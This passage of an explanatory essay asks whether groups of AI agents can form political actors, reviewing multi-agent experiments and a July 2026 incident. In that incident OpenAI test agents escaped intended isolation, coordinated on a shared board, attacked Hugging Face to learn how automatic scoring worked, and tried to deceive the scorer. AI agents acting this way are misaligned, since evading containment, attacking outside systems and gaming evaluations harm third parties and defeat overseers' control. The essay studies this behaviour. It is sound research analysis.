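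If a developer trained all the agents to care about one another, or an operator gave them the same goal, the group could act together very reliably. But it wouldn't support Axelrod's existence proof, because the developer or operator would have created its unity.

Hammond and colleagues consider a broader kind of emergence, in which a group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has alone. They would attribute a goal to a group whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour, as when we say that a termite colony is trying to build a mound. A group could pass this test however it formed, whether its members were coerced or were copies with a common purpose. In early 2025 they knew of no example of such collective agency among advanced AI agents.

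### What happens when an operator resets an agent?

An operator could remove an AI agent's commitments by deleting its memory. A commitment could then survive on one side only, which can't happen in a standard run of the tribute model. Suppose B's operator did this after the joint refusal. C would still have a record of B's help and might help B in return, but B would have no record of any reason to help C. A could then threaten C again with a good chance of success.

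Operators can also copy memories. A new agent that started with C's records could have the same ties to B without having dealt with B itself. In the model, an actor builds commitments only through its own payments and wars.

Deleting an agent's memory leaves its training and instructions in place, which suggests a way to tell coercion from common origin. Operators could remove both the threats and all memory of past dealings. If the agents still acted together, extortion couldn't explain it. If they stopped, they must have been relying on the threats or on their shared history. Kumar and colleagues ran part of this test by removing their agents' memory. The agents running GLM-5.3 stopped forming coalitions, even though they were all copies of the same model.

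## What have groups of AI agents done together?

In an early experiment, language-model agents that robbed one another ended up under a single ruler. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put nine agents running GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, into a simple world of food and land. They wanted to see whether the agents would move from a war of all against all to submission to a sovereign, as Thomas Hobbes had described.

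Each agent began with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day it could farm, offer a trade, rob another agent or give something away, though none ever gave anything away. An agent facing a robbery could resist, with the stronger of the two more likely to win, or concede and permanently become the robber's subordinate. The robber could then take whatever it liked from the subordinate, and was supposed to protect it from everyone else.

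This resembles tribute because giving in to a threat ties the victim to the extorter. Unlike a tribute payment, a single concession creates the whole bond and gives one side authority over the other.

All four runs with the standard settings ended with every agent under one ruler. Across 85 runs, most of them with altered settings, Dai and colleagues compared what the agents did before and after this happened:

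| Share of all actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies | 39% | 4% |
| Robberies that the target resisted | 31% | 1% |
| Farming | 48% | 74% |
| Trade offers | 13% | 23% |

The instructions and rules account for much of this. Submission was permanent, and a superior that submitted to another agent brought all its subordinates along. The number of independent agents could therefore fall but never rise, and eight submissions were enough to leave one ruler. The instructions also required subordinates to accept all of their superior's actions and barred them from acting against it, whereas rebellion was possible under Axelrod's rules.

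Hunger can't explain most of the fighting either. Ten units of land produced an average of five units of food a day, and an agent ate one. But the instructions told agents to value land, victories and status, and said that farming would not raise their status.

Agents that remembered only the previous day took more than 90 days on average to reach a single ruler, compared with 21 days in the standard run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail. Dai and colleagues suggest that agents with longer memories recognised the advantage of conceding sooner. A simpler explanation is that agents were instructed to concede only after losing to the same robber many times, and an agent with one day of memory could hardly keep track of those losses.

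The rules did not determine the whole result. They seem to have let subordinates rob one another, but subordinates seldom did. A single ruler wasn't guaranteed in practice either. When Dai and colleagues made the language model's choices more predictable, the agents only robbed and resisted, and a ruler emerged late or not at all.

The experiment is weak evidence for the tribute mechanism. It shows that language-model agents can follow a rule that turns extortion into obedience, but the rule itself creates the unified actor, as in Cederman's models of conquest.

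Later work gives more support to the idea that alliances depend on memory than to the idea that they last. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, which used much newer models and had no rule of submission, coalitions also depended on memory but often broke up.

### Do allies keep their promises?

In the board game Diplomacy, nothing enforces an alliance. Seven European powers negotiate, write their moves in secret and reveal them together. A player's army can add its strength to another player's attack or defence, much as an ally does in the tribute model, but the player can promise this help and then withhold it.

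According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), language models broke 60 to 78% of their promises to support another player or to attack. If each promise is independent, a player who needs help from two allies would get it from both between 5 and 16% of the time. The models were better at keeping promises to defend someone or stay neutral.

The models were also more likely to betray their immediate neighbours, who are natural allies early in the game and competitors later. In Axelrod's runs, by contrast, the first commitments usually formed between neighbours and could grow into clusters.

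These figures probably overstate how unreliable such agents would be outside Diplomacy. Only one player can win the game outright, so betraying an ally at the right moment is part of playing well. The tests also used small models as the main opponents.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and found that most didn't change their approach after a betrayal or when a new alliance appeared. OpenAI's o1, a strong planner, sometimes played worse when it could negotiate, apparently because the volume of messages overwhelmed it. Newer models may do better, but these results show no sign of the process that builds Axelrod's clusters.

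In the Diplomacy games, the models could make alliances but often didn't act on them, so the results don't support the tribute mechanism or any other reliable route to joint action.

### Can agents build a coalition by agreement?

More recent work on coalitions mostly leaves out threats. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) treats the problem as a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about who belongs to its own coalition. A coalition's value comes from how well its members perform a task together. For example, an agent that writes good code might join one that is good at finding errors, because each makes the other more useful.

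That route to joint action relies on mutual benefit. It leaves out what drives alliances in the tribute model, where an ally's value depends on who the opponent is. Ten units of help are worthless against an attacker with 10,000, but they can decide the outcome against one slightly stronger than its target.

In *Digital Pantheon* (2026), agents representing Flemish parties negotiate a programme for government after the 2019 election. The study compares their programme with the agreement that three real parties adopted, and traces each clause to a party and its manifesto.

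A programme of this kind gives a coalition a common policy, which Axelrod's clusters lack, and it can include measures that some members would not have chosen. But the members still have to carry it out, and comparing the programme with the real agreement can't show whether the agents would have done so. The agents were also trained to stay faithful to their parties. The study is evidence that negotiation can produce a joint decision, but it didn't test whether extortion could.

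### When is a group more than its members?

Judging these cases by eye is risky, because agents can look coordinated when they are only reacting to the same events. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a statistical test to tell the two apart.

One study used a guessing game in which each agent names a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

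Suppose ten agents each guess 6, and their guesses must add up to 64. The total is 60, so they all go up to 7. Now the total is 70, so they all go back to 6. They can repeat this forever. To win, four of them have to go up while the other six stay at 6, so the agents must act differently from one another in a way that serves the shared goal.

Riedl looked for synergy, meaning information that several agents provide together but none provides alone. Imagine two people who each toss a coin and win if the coins match. Either coin alone tells us nothing about whether they won, but the two together tell us everything. One of his measures applies this idea to the whole group:

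S = I(V now; V next) − the sum over all agents of I(X now; V next)

Here V is the group's error (its total minus the target), X is one agent's guess compared with an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each individual guess provides separately.

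For example, suppose the current error gives us one bit, telling us whether the next total will be too high or too low. If no single guess helps us predict this, S = 1 − 0 = 1. If all ten agents move in lockstep, each guess gives us the same bit, and S = 1 − 10 = −9. The measure subtracts shared information once for every agent, so a tightly aligned group can get a low score. Riedl therefore also tested pairs and trios of agents. He compared the results with data in which he had either shuffled which agent made which guess or shifted the agents' guesses in time so that they no longer lined up.

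His main experiments used groups of ten agents running GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, under three sets of instructions:

- With only the rules of the game, groups showed strong synergy over time but little alignment between agents.
- When each agent also had a persona, with an occupation, personality and values, the agents developed stable differences.
- When the instructions also asked them to think about what other agents might do, their differences began to complement one another and serve the goal.

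*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reviews the experiment and reports that groups did better only when they had both synergy and alignment.

These agents shared a target, and a line in their instructions made them more likely to divide the work. They could therefore act together without payments, threats or alliances.

However, the test doesn't identify a political actor. In the tribute model, whether a target pays or fights depends on the strength of both sides, so knowing both enemies' wealth can predict the choice much better than knowing only one's, and enemies could therefore show synergy too. Riedl's check for alignment with a common goal helps rule out such cases, but a group could pass that check without having any way to make a decision for all its members.

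### What happened in the Hugging Face incident?

The largest known case of joint action occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but many found a way to leave messages for one another. Some then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

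Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They still tried to get a passing score, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scoring worked. During the period the researchers studied, the agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

The researchers had about 1,300 agent transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on AI assistants to read them. These assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues warn that the assistants made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents in the transcripts were coordinated, so the counts of motives and assignments below are rough.

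### Did the agents act as one?

Axelrod's three criteria for a new political actor (control, collective action and recognition) give mixed results.

One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], had real but loose **control** over others. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, whereas an equal share among several hundred agents would have been well under 1%. The researchers picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. It could set aims and hand out tasks, which the leader of a tribute cluster can't do.

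The agents also developed rules for shared work, including holds, vetoes and named owners. One team had agreed that only one agent should write to a shared store. When the store's file disappeared and that agent stopped answering, another agent announced a countdown to allow time for a veto, then replaced the file. The first agent thanked it when it returned.

But other agents ignored holds, and one gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal before going ahead. At least one declined to join because it considered the attack malicious. Nobody appears to have had the power to make the others obey.

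**Collective action** is the strongest part of the case. Of 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. Participation rose from about 20% within hours of a technical breakthrough, as agents left other projects to take part. PHASEONE[big] was not one of the attack's main coordinators, and other agents took over that role.

This group of agents comes closer to Pettit's idea of a group agent than a tribute cluster does, because its members made new plans for the same goal when their opportunities changed. They also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would read their records to check how they had got their answers, and they spent days trying to pass this check by deception, though OpenAI wasn't using it.

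**Recognition** is harder to judge. The agents wrote of a "collective" and of "peers", and asked the board for consent as if it were a single body. David Rein, a METR employee who didn't work on the investigation, also later called the agents a "complex mini-society", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

That is only a description, though. Recognition in Axelrod's sense requires outsiders to take the group's joint action into account when they deal with it. Hugging Face treated the agents as intruders and cut off their access. There was no agreement with the group, and no sign that anyone could have made one that bound all its members.

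### Was there coercion or lasting commitment?

Some agents came under pressure. Coordinators looked for volunteers to run experiments that would probably make the volunteers fail their own tasks but might teach other agents something. One agent agreed, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to "honor commit", arguing that it had little left to lose and that the result could help hundreds of others. The first agent apparently decided to go ahead, citing fairness and the benefit to the group.

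The pressure here came from argument and an earlier promise, without any threat to punish a refusal.

These sacrifices may also have been smaller than they seem. Many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances of passing, and an agent with a 2% chance loses very little by giving it up. One agent that had proposed one kind of experiment decided against a riskier version of its own because it thought it still had a good chance of passing and might lose it.

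Help usually didn't depend on repayment. The researchers found a few explicit trades, but most agents shared what they learned freely, and the researchers didn't notice any trying to live off the others' work. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, the AI analysis found an interest in the scoring system in 97. It found direct assignments or a division of labour in 25, and a wish to help peers or return favours in 21. (An agent could have several motives.)

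The agents' ties were also too brief to test Axelrod's idea of commitment. Many of the most active agents stopped running early on July 12, probably for a reason outside their control, and activity on the board soon fell. Their work lasted longer. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to PHASEONE[big], which had the same task and a much larger budget. After July 13, a new group of agents found the board and adopted a method its first users had developed for signing messages.

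The incident therefore suggests that agents can come to act together because they share a problem, have a place to communicate and tend strongly to cooperate. It provides no evidence that extortion built the group.

We can't determine from the investigation which of these factors mattered most. About 95% of the agents were copies of the same internal OpenAI model, and one OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Almost all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so an agent didn't have to be an exact copy of the others to join in. But OpenAI had made both models, and their agents had the same kind of task and often faced the same obstacle. Researchers could test whether the cooperation depended on these similarities by safely recreating the situation with models from different developers and tasks that put agents in competition.
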